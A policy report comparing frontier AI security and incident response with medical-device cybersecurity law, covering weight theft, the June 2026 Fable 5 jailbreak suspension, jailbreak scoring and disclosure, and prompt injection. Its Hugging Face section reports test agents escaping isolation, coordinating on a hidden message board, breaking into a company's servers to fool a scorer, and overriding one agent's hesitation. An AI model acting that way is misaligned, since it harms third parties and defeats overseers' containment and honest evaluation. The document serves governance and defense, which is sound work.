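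The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The models had advantages that a real attacker might lack. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless told organizations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

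RAND's attacker classes are based on the assumption that skill is scarce, which may no longer hold. An attacker with little expertise and a capable model could now attempt some intrusions that once took a professional team, and could repeat them at little expense. RAND warned in 2024 that its feasibility scores might change substantially. AI should affect digital attacks most, since it is less help in bribing a guard or breaking down a door. That strengthens the case for removing network routes to the weights instead of defending those routes with more software.

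Attackers are also improving faster than most companies review their security. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks a frontier model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. That is almost a sixfold increase in a year, and newer models have since exceeded the trend. The FDA suggests that device manufacturers repeat their security tests about once a year, which would be too slow for systems that store model weights.

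Defenders can use the same models. At around $50 a run, a developer could have an AI attack its own network every night, then fix the weaknesses the AI finds. Developers also have the strongest models before anyone publishes comparable weights. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* put this lead at about four months, but AISI cautions that the figure does not predict how soon published models will match the larger advances that began with Mythos Preview. A thief who stole one of the strongest models could immediately use it to attack another developer.

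### After a theft

A device recall depends on the manufacturer knowing roughly who has the product and on those people wanting it fixed. A thief who steals model weights would not want a safer version, even if the developer could deliver one. Thiergart notes that someone with the weights can undo the safety training a developer added before release.

Published weights are hard to recall from people who want to misuse them. A recall is easier when a hidden flaw harms the model's own users, because most of them would gladly install a replacement.

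The developer can still repair much of what surrounds a stolen copy:

| Part | Can the developer still fix it? |
|---|---|
| A readable copy of the weights | No |
| An encrypted copy without its key | In effect, by keeping the key safe or destroying it |
| The flaw that let the thief in | Yes, on its own servers |
| Stolen passwords and keys | Yes, by replacing them |
| The hosted version of the model | Yes, by changing its safeguards or retraining it |
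| Other people's software that the model could attack | No, but it can warn them |

Encrypting model weights is the closest equivalent to recalling a medical device. If the weights are readable only on the developer's own chips, a thief who copies the file cannot yet use them. This is a strong reason to require encryption during computation as well as in storage, since the weights are otherwise exposed whenever the model runs.

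The developer should also retrain or monitor the hosted version, because the thief can search a private copy for jailbreaks and then try them on the public service. None of these measures recovers the stolen weights. Device security relies on quickly fixing the flaws that appear after sale, but weights have to stay secure until the model no longer matters.

### Publishing the defenses

Hospitals have to act on manufacturers' security information about their devices. Nobody outside an AI company maintains its weights store, so publishing details of the store's security would mainly help attackers. A thief who knew how much unusual traffic triggers an alarm could stay below that amount, and a list of the people who can approve access would show whom to bribe. At SL4, RAND asks companies to treat details of their security system as sensitive.

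Too much secrecy is also dangerous. When a company says only that its security is strong, the public can no more evaluate that claim than patients could evaluate St. Jude's blanket denial. RAND argued that policymakers need to understand how a company's measures translate into actual security, since a theft can harm people outside the company.

Companies could reconcile the two by publishing the measures that still work when an attacker knows about them, such as a hardware limit on traffic. The SL5 draft publicly recommends such a limit but lets each company choose the number. They could share alarm thresholds, staff names and network plans only with outside inspectors. Anthropic takes a similar approach with its risk reports, which it publishes with sensitive details removed and aims to submit to independent reviewers.

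Flaws in widely used software are an exception. A developer that finds one should report it through coordinated disclosure, as a device manufacturer would, so that other companies running the software can install the fix.

### Whether SL5 is worth pursuing

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that no defense could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The SL5 draft's open questions support this view, since the draft relies on chips that do not yet exist and on vetting that may not work. Thiergart conceded in the 2025 talk that the effort was probably about three years late, but argued that even an incomplete version would make attacks much more expensive. His argument is sound because even a state has a limited number of top hackers, but it supports adding defenses one at a time more clearly than it supports a claim to have reached SL5.

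Another objection is that the measures would cripple the companies they protect. Thiergart, who favors SL5, acknowledged that US security clearances take too long, many technical staff are not US citizens, strict compartments would slow research, and few engineers would move to a remote data center. The Task Force responded by designing its own vetting levels and letting staff work from secure offices linked to the data center. The draft also confines the tightest rules to the enclaves, so most research can continue outside them.

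Cost is another obstacle. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would need tens of billions of dollars, and argues that companies will not spend enough on their own because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind competitors. Nevo proposes that the government first pay for research and small pilot sites, then build and own the full-scale centers. Companies could then adopt SL5 if models became dangerous enough, without working under its restrictions in the meantime. The plan's weakness is that someone has to recognize that danger early enough. The Task Force's target for switching SL5 on is six months, but published models recently trailed the frontier in cyber skills by only four.

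Critics also ask why anyone should guard weights so heavily if foreign rivals will soon have equally good models. Thiergart answers that an attacker may want to sabotage a model as well as steal it, particularly once AI does much of the research and losing a few weeks could decide who leads. This argument does not depend on one country being ahead, but it calls for defenses against sabotage as well as theft. A limit on outgoing traffic would not stop a saboteur, who needs only to get a small amount of bad data or code in. The pump's defenses against forged commands are more useful here, and the SL5 draft has an equivalent rule that chips run only signed code.

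## The suspension of Fable and Mythos in June 2026

A developer can protect a model's weights from theft and still lose control of how people use the hosted model. In June 2026 the US government treated one such loss of control as a national security threat. Anthropic had released two versions of its most capable model on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations for defending computer systems. On June 12, Anthropic switched off both versions for all customers worldwide.

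### From release to shutdown and back

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon tells senior officials about a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order restricting access by foreign nationals |
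| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the order |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Researchers at Amazon found the bypass while testing Fable 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

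Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, testified to Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). A call may have prompted that evaluation, so both accounts can be true. In that case, the government had only about a day to study the bypass, although it had helped test the model's safeguards before release.

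Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, even inside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut out everyone.

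The two sides disagree about whether the suspension was avoidable. According to Reuters, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "refused" to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and said that officials had given no details in their first call. Few companies could fix an unspecified flaw in 90 minutes, but if Herrera and Nolan's sources are right, Anthropic already had Amazon's report and could probably have guessed which flaw the officials meant.

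### How serious the bypass was

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a demonstration that had uncovered a few minor software vulnerabilities, all already known. On June 30, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic argued that this gave attackers nothing new. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. But administration officials told Fox Business that the bypass had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's comparison is the better evidence because anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it, but Anthropic had an interest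 in the result.

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. People who defend software also routinely do much of what Fable 5 had done. Willison (2026), who writes about AI and programming, quoted the argument that developers cannot remove the ability to do such work without making a model worse at fixing bugs.

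### Rating a jailbreak

The FDA distinguishes between controlled and uncontrolled risk, and software engineers have the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but in June 2026 neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed scale for jailbreaks. Three proposals overlap but measure different things: a draft from Anthropic and its partners; *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank; and a formula in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a company that collects and tests jailbreaks.

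| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help an attacker gets? | Yes, compared with existing tools | Yes | Yes |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much effort turns it into an attack? | Yes | No | No |
| How easily can others obtain it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it work in long tasks as well as single questions? | No | Yes | No |
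| How many companies' models does it affect? | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic adds up its four scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops at 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that Amazon found would rate at or near the bottom.

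Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense when deciding whether to shut a model down, but it could hide a problem that many companies share. Anthropic counts other AI models among the existing tools, so a jailbreak that gets the same dangerous help from every company's model might look mild to each company. 0DIN's formula instead gives a higher score to jailbreaks that affect more companies. Out of 10 points, a jailbreak earns 2.5 for breadth if it affects all five companies tested and 0.5 if it affects only one.

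### What Anthropic changed and who checked it

Anthropic's main change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, blocking those that look dangerous. The company trained it to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

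The drawback is more false alarms during ordinary programming. Suppose Fable 5 receives a million programming requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones. Sending flagged requests to an older model disrupts users much less than Contec's patch disrupted hospitals, because users still get an answer.

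The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) provided the outside check. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That verdict is hard to interpret because it came secondhand and without figures, and because it also covered the old safeguards, whose reported failure had led to the shutdown. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes had persuaded them. The FDA's reviewers, by comparison, expect to see outside testers' original report.

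Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on procedures for these and later models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to require a license again. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the government has not disclosed the exact terms and that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the order. Device manufacturers, by contrast, can work to deadlines that the FDA publishes.

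### Patching one attack or a whole class

Anthropic did far better than device manufacturers at delivering a fix. It took both models offline less than five hours after receiving the order, and restored Fable 5 with a new safeguard about three weeks after Amazon's report. Every user got the safeguard at once, without the clinic visits that the pacemaker update had required. But withdrawing a model also causes harm. The organizations that lost Mythos 5, including the National Security Agency (NSA), were using it to find flaws in their own software, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

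It is harder to know how much protection the new safeguard adds, because the 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report and does not show how many other techniques would produce the same behavior. A classifier is better than a list of banned phrases because it can recognize a reworded request. But CNAS explains that a classifier learns the boundary between safe and dangerous requests from examples and never learns it perfectly, so it will always misclassify some dangerous requests as safe.

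Research from 2025 gave little reason to trust safeguards tested only against known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks specifically for each of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of them.

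Commercial safeguards have since improved, but so have attacks. CNAS reports that in January 2026 nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours against Anthropic's defenses. In February AISI developed a stronger attack method that doesn't require access to a model's weights. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

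According to Anthropic's documentation, AISI also found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours of starting, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic said in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on only a limited range of requests, but the public could not easily judge how wide that range was.

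Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 0DIN's collection included 130 jailbreaks that worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 that worked on Opus 4.8 and 11 that worked on Fable 5. The shutdown interrupted the testing, so 11 is a minimum. The fall of more than 90% from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 suggests that Anthropic's fixes carry over to many known attacks, but AISI's experience suggests that skilled testers can still find new ones quickly.

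A regulator would therefore learn more about a hosted model by asking how long expert testers take to find a new jailbreak, how much dangerous help it produces and how quickly the developer responds. Asking whether the model has any known jailbreaks would reveal little. A device manufacturer can usually close a reported flaw for good, as BD did with the faulty networking code in its pumps, but fixing a jailbreak only makes the next one harder to find.

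### Why prompt injection may never be fixed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads. Its December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database carries it out. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. But a language model receives both as one stream of text and has no reliable internal boundary between them.

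The NCSC advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to use ordinary software outside the model to limit what they can do. Suppose an assistant reads a worker's email and can forward files. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward a confidential contract. The developer can train a filter on that email, but the next one will have different wording. If ordinary software let the assistant send files only to addresses inside the company, it would stop the attack however the attacker worded the email. The worker could then no longer use the assistant to send files to customers. A company that cannot accept either this limit or the remaining risk should probably not use the assistant for this job.

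The duty to patch in medical device law fits these cases if a "patch" can include a change to what the system is allowed to do, but it fits badly if regulators expect every report to lead to a repaired model.

### Where researchers can report AI flaws

Section 524B requires device manufacturers to plan for coordinated disclosure, which begins with an address where researchers can send reports. In August 2026, AI companies offered very uneven access to such channels, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper manages research at a training program for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

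| Company and subject | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Program open to anyone | No payment |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Paid bug bounty | Only accepted applicants, who must sign a nondisclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, the same weapons | Paid bug bounty | The same |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form | Nowhere to explain the method |
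| SpaceXAI | Email address | No assurance of a reply |
| Meta | Outside the scope of its disclosure program | No dedicated route |

After the June shutdown, Anthropic launched an open bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Researchers sign no nondisclosure agreement, can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask why Anthropic's bounty program for weapons is so much more restrictive, and suspect the reason is government pressure more than the danger involved.

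Google has defended its approach by arguing that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields, so a disclosure program is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if fixes take as long as Google says, the company can still use a report to identify which weaknesses to work on and which accounts to watch.

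Researchers who test whether a model will help with a crime also risk legal trouble, because they are usually breaking the company's terms of use, and the legal protection that companies promise to security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Developers worry that a record of reported flaws could help an injured person prove negligence. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA addressed a similar fear by offering not to enforce one reporting duty against manufacturers that warned customers and fixed flaws promptly. The June episode, by contrast, may have taught AI companies that a flaw reported to the government can lead to the loss of their best product. An administration source told Axios that Anthropic would have avoided this by fixing the flaw or pausing access, but no published rule guaranteed that.

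### Standard reports and shared flaws

Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025) set out a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed three changes:

1. Researchers would submit flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct while testing.
2. Developers would run disclosure programs covering many kinds of flaw, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules.
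3. A coordinating body would pass each report to everyone it might affect, including other developers.

The proposal uses the word "flaw" because it covers safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities. The existing catalogue, CVE, is poorly suited to many of these flaws because it ties each record to particular versions of a product. A developer may change a hosted model's safeguards overnight without giving users a new version number, and users have nothing to patch. A jailbreak may also work in 30 of 100 attempts one day and 5 of 100 the next, so a useful report needs a success rate and a date.

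The strongest reason for the third proposal is that the same flaw can affect several companies' models. CISA could trace the URGENT/11 flaws to one shared component, but a jailbreak can work on models from several companies that share no code. Researchers have to try it on each model to find out which ones it affects, and a researcher bound by one company's nondisclosure agreement may not be free to tell the others.

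Some ways to share information about AI flaws already exist. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can exchange it under an agreement. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends AI flaw reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has brokered software fixes between companies since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body that would grade reports, notify every affected company at once and publish figures on how long fixes take, though this body would depend on companies choosing to cooperate.

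CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the NSA, which could reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and recommend a response. This might have settled the June argument over Amazon's report before the shutdown. Government agencies can also see classified information about attackers. But the NSA both defends American computers and spies on foreign ones, so it might prefer to keep some flaws secret. Researchers may also be more willing to report to a body that has no power to take a model offline.

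Any such body would also have to reject bad reports. SecurityWeek described one researcher's claim to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

### Whether to publish

Publishing a flaw puts pressure on a company that would rather ignore it, and lets customers and regulators judge the company's claims. In the dispute over Amazon's report, secrecy left outsiders to choose between Anthropic's account and the government's. Nondisclosure agreements can hide flaws even after a company has fixed them, which protects its reputation more than the public. Researchers who cannot publish or get paid may also sell what they find to criminals.

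The case against publishing is stronger for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. Customers can respond to a published software flaw by installing the patch or isolating the machine, but they can do nothing about a working jailbreak, which anyone with an account can try as soon as it is published. The jailbreak may also work on other companies' models and on published weights, which nobody can patch. Publication carries some risk even after a fix, because an attacker can study the old jailbreak and look for a variation that the classifier misses.

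Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a compromise in which researchers would keep the exact prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or an agreed waiting period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies without waiting. This would have been enough to inform the public debate in June, because people only needed to know how much help Fable 5 had given and whether other models gave the same help.

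The compromise works less well when a company does not respond. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. A researcher who finds an ordinary software flaw can set a deadline and publish the details if the company does not fix it. Publishing this jailbreak might have helped someone build the weapon, so Barton-Cooper could not safely threaten to do so. A regulator with the power to demand an answer from the company could supply that pressure instead.

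## The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

The dispute over Fable 5 concerned a model that Anthropic had already released. A month later, agents running mainly on an OpenAI model that the company never meant to sell broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models and data. The break-in happened during internal testing, so a review at the point of sale would have come too late.

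### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them on a test called ExploitGym as agents, which work through a task on their own using software tools. To pass a task, an agent has to break into a practice program and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, so that it could measure the models' full ability. It placed the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access and intended each to work alone.

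Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI said in its August 26 technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Stuck agents discovered they could leave messages in an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used flaws in that service to reach the internet.

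OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, but the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

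The agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and used them together with previously unknown flaws in the company's software. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it offers to the public.

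Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) had given an incomplete explanation on July 21, saying that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the calculated flags would have passed anyway and the attack gained the agents nothing.

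According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents refused to join, writing that the activity was clearly hacking. Another paused, writing that it should not harm a real company's systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including about 1,300 full transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. But they spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They published their own report, although OpenAI set its scope, which excluded the company's safeguards and its own response, and could remove confidential details. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models.

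### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents in training using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to a hacking test, and they decide not to stop it |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the package service, blocks the known flaws and resumes testing |
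| July 8 | Agents find another way to the internet and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the two events and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

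Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found the attack partly with AI tools that sort through security alerts, removed the intruder, and reported the attack to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyze the records with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked them because the material looked like an attack. They instead used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own computers. The safeguards had raised the same kind of false alarm that Anthropic's new classifier caused for programmers, but during an emergency.

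OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried that the breach had exposed its data. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice its agents' hacking until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. The alert on July 19 was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI itself, where they gained administrator access to a research computing cluster.

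OpenAI therefore had its first warning more than six weeks before the break-in. The team that saw the message board in May did not get the information to the people who handled the July 5 outage. Those people fixed the flaws they could see and restarted the tests. Device makers can make the same mistake, which is why the FDA wants the plan for handling flaws to name the people responsible.

Hugging Face had found its intruder without help. A victim that cannot do so depends on the developer to notice the intrusion and report it, and a reporting deadline helps only with the reporting.

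### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarizes coverage by the Guardian and the BBC, Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public. He wants civil penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing state investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

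*California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reported the allegation that OpenAI's agents had escaped containment more than 80 times. OpenAI replied that the complaint "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. This reply has some support, since The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. But OpenAI may still have handled the problem badly, and the warnings it received in May and June are the stronger part of the case against it.

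The nuisance claim could apply more widely than the laws used against Illumina and Contec. The Illumina case depended on sales to the government, and Florida's action against Contec depended on what the company had told buyers. Hugging Face had not bought the research model, which was not for sale. MLex (2026) reported that Alabama was using consumer protection law and had subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after a group of states demanded that the company halt the tests until it could run them safely. All these actions came after the harm, and a judge who granted California's request would have to base testing rules on one company's failures.

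### Rules for products still on trial

Device law does have rules for products that are not yet for sale. A manufacturer can apply for an investigational device exemption to run a clinical study of an unapproved device. Section 524B does not list these applications among the submissions it covers, so its duties do not apply to them. The FDA instead recommends a smaller cybersecurity file for them, described in an appendix to its 2026 guidance.

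The file includes a software bill of materials and three of the four architecture views. It includes the fourth view only for functions that could endanger a patient, such as programming an implant. The labeling should explain the device's connections and their general risks, and the study's consent form should mention cybersecurity. The FDA says that a threat model, a risk assessment and security test results could be helpful, but does not specifically recommend them. It wants to leave room for innovation during trials, and it expects the design to change before the device is sold. Reviewers can still raise security questions after the FDA permits the trial.

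An equivalent file for internal tests of AI agents might look like this:

| Trial device | Internal AI test | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the whole system | Every service that the agents can reach, directly or through another service | The package service had a route to the internet |
| View of harm to many patients | What many agents could do through anything they share | About 1,200 agents used one message board |
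| View of how updates reach the device | How staff would stop a test, and who can order it | Staff had let a test continue after the June alert |
| Views of dangerous functions | Which safeguards are off, and what replaces each one | Monitors of the agents' reasoning were not running on these tests |
| Software bill of materials | Software in the test environment | On July 19 agents used a publicly known flaw in an operating system |
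| Patient's consent | No equivalent | Hugging Face had agreed to nothing |

The last row is the main reason not to copy the FDA's lighter approach. A trial device usually reaches fewer people than a device on sale, and those people have accepted the risk. But the ExploitGym agents were more dangerous than the public product. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they ran with the public product's instructions and software. The file for an internal test should therefore include the threat model and test results that the FDA treats as optional for trials.

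It is also hard to decide which tests need a file. A clinical trial has an obvious beginning, but a developer runs experiments constantly. A rule limited to hacking tests would have missed the start of this problem, because the first agents to misuse the package service in May were in ordinary training. One was trying to complete a spreadsheet whose linked files it could not open. OpenAI's new monitoring rule may offer a better trigger. It covers reinforcement learning and evaluations whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

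A regulator could not review every such run in advance without halting research. It could instead approve the testing environment and a written procedure, and let the developer run any test that stayed within them. The FDA already does something similar when it authorizes a plan for retraining the AI in a medical device. Banning tests without safeguards would be simpler, but developers and governments would know less about what a model can do when they decide how to handle its release.

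Approval alone might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, so a reviewer might well have accepted the file. A rule about when to stop a test would probably have helped more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made that estimate already knowing what the attack looked like, and the next one may look different. METR also wants companies to log such incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst.

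### When the product is the attacker

A device manufacturer's threat model assumes that someone outside the product is trying to compromise it. Even when a hacked device is only a route to other equipment, a person still directs the attack. At Hugging Face, however, no outsider had tampered with the model, and no human had told the agents to attack.

Much of the method still works if engineers map the routes that lead out of the model as well as those that lead in. Where the pump's manufacturer assumes that the hospital network is hostile, the developer would assume that its agents will try everything they can reach, including one another. Each route out would need a defense and a test, and the package service would have been among the highest priorities.

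The closest existing model is the insider threat. The pump can reject a forged command because the sender lacks the secret key, but OpenAI had given its agents valid credentials for the package service. Checking identity does little to stop an authorized user from misusing their access. RAND's recommended measures against dishonest employees are more useful, such as giving each user minimal access and requiring a second approval for dangerous actions. That approval has to come from outside the group of agents, since the agent that paused at Hugging Face resumed on another agent's word.

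Engineers also need to decide how capable an attacker to plan for, which is harder for an AI test environment than for a pump. RAND's security levels start from known classes of attacker, but ExploitGym was meant to measure how well the models could hack. The test environment had to withstand an ability OpenAI had not yet measured, so a careful developer would build one for a much stronger model than expected.

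Probability, which the FDA leaves out of its security assessments, is partly useful for assessing AI models. Nobody can rerun a human attacker's decision 10,000 times, but a developer can run a model that many times and count how often it tries to break out. The count can be misleading when agents share what they find. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, at least one agent in a test of 10,000 would almost certainly succeed, and it could post the route for the others. If safeguards made each agent 100 times less likely to find a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds would still be about 10%.

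A pump's manufacturer can pass some of the remaining risk on to a hospital by warning it. Of the steps in the medical device approach, this one transfers least well to AI. Hugging Face had no warning that OpenAI was testing hacking agents, and OpenAI could not have known which companies to warn, because the agents chose the target.

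## AI laws and bills set beside Section 524B

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on frontier AI. One would require outside audits and prompt incident reports, and the other would require developers to maintain a working way to shut down their models. California already had a frontier AI law in force, New York had enacted one, and the European Union had begun applying its own in 2025. None of these laws includes the central requirement of Section 524B, that a manufacturer submit security evidence before the FDA will let it sell a device.

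### The European Union's cybersecurity duty

The EU's AI Act comes closest to ordering a developer to protect its model. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

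The Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail, much as FDA guidance does for Section 524B. A developer can follow the Code as a signatory or show in some other way that it meets the law. Signatories set a "security goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders and outside groups other than states. Those are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 covers. The Code also recommends measures such as a register of every place where the weights are stored, encryption, outside security reviews and simulated attacks. A developer is exempt if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which makes sense because a thief could download the more capable model instead.

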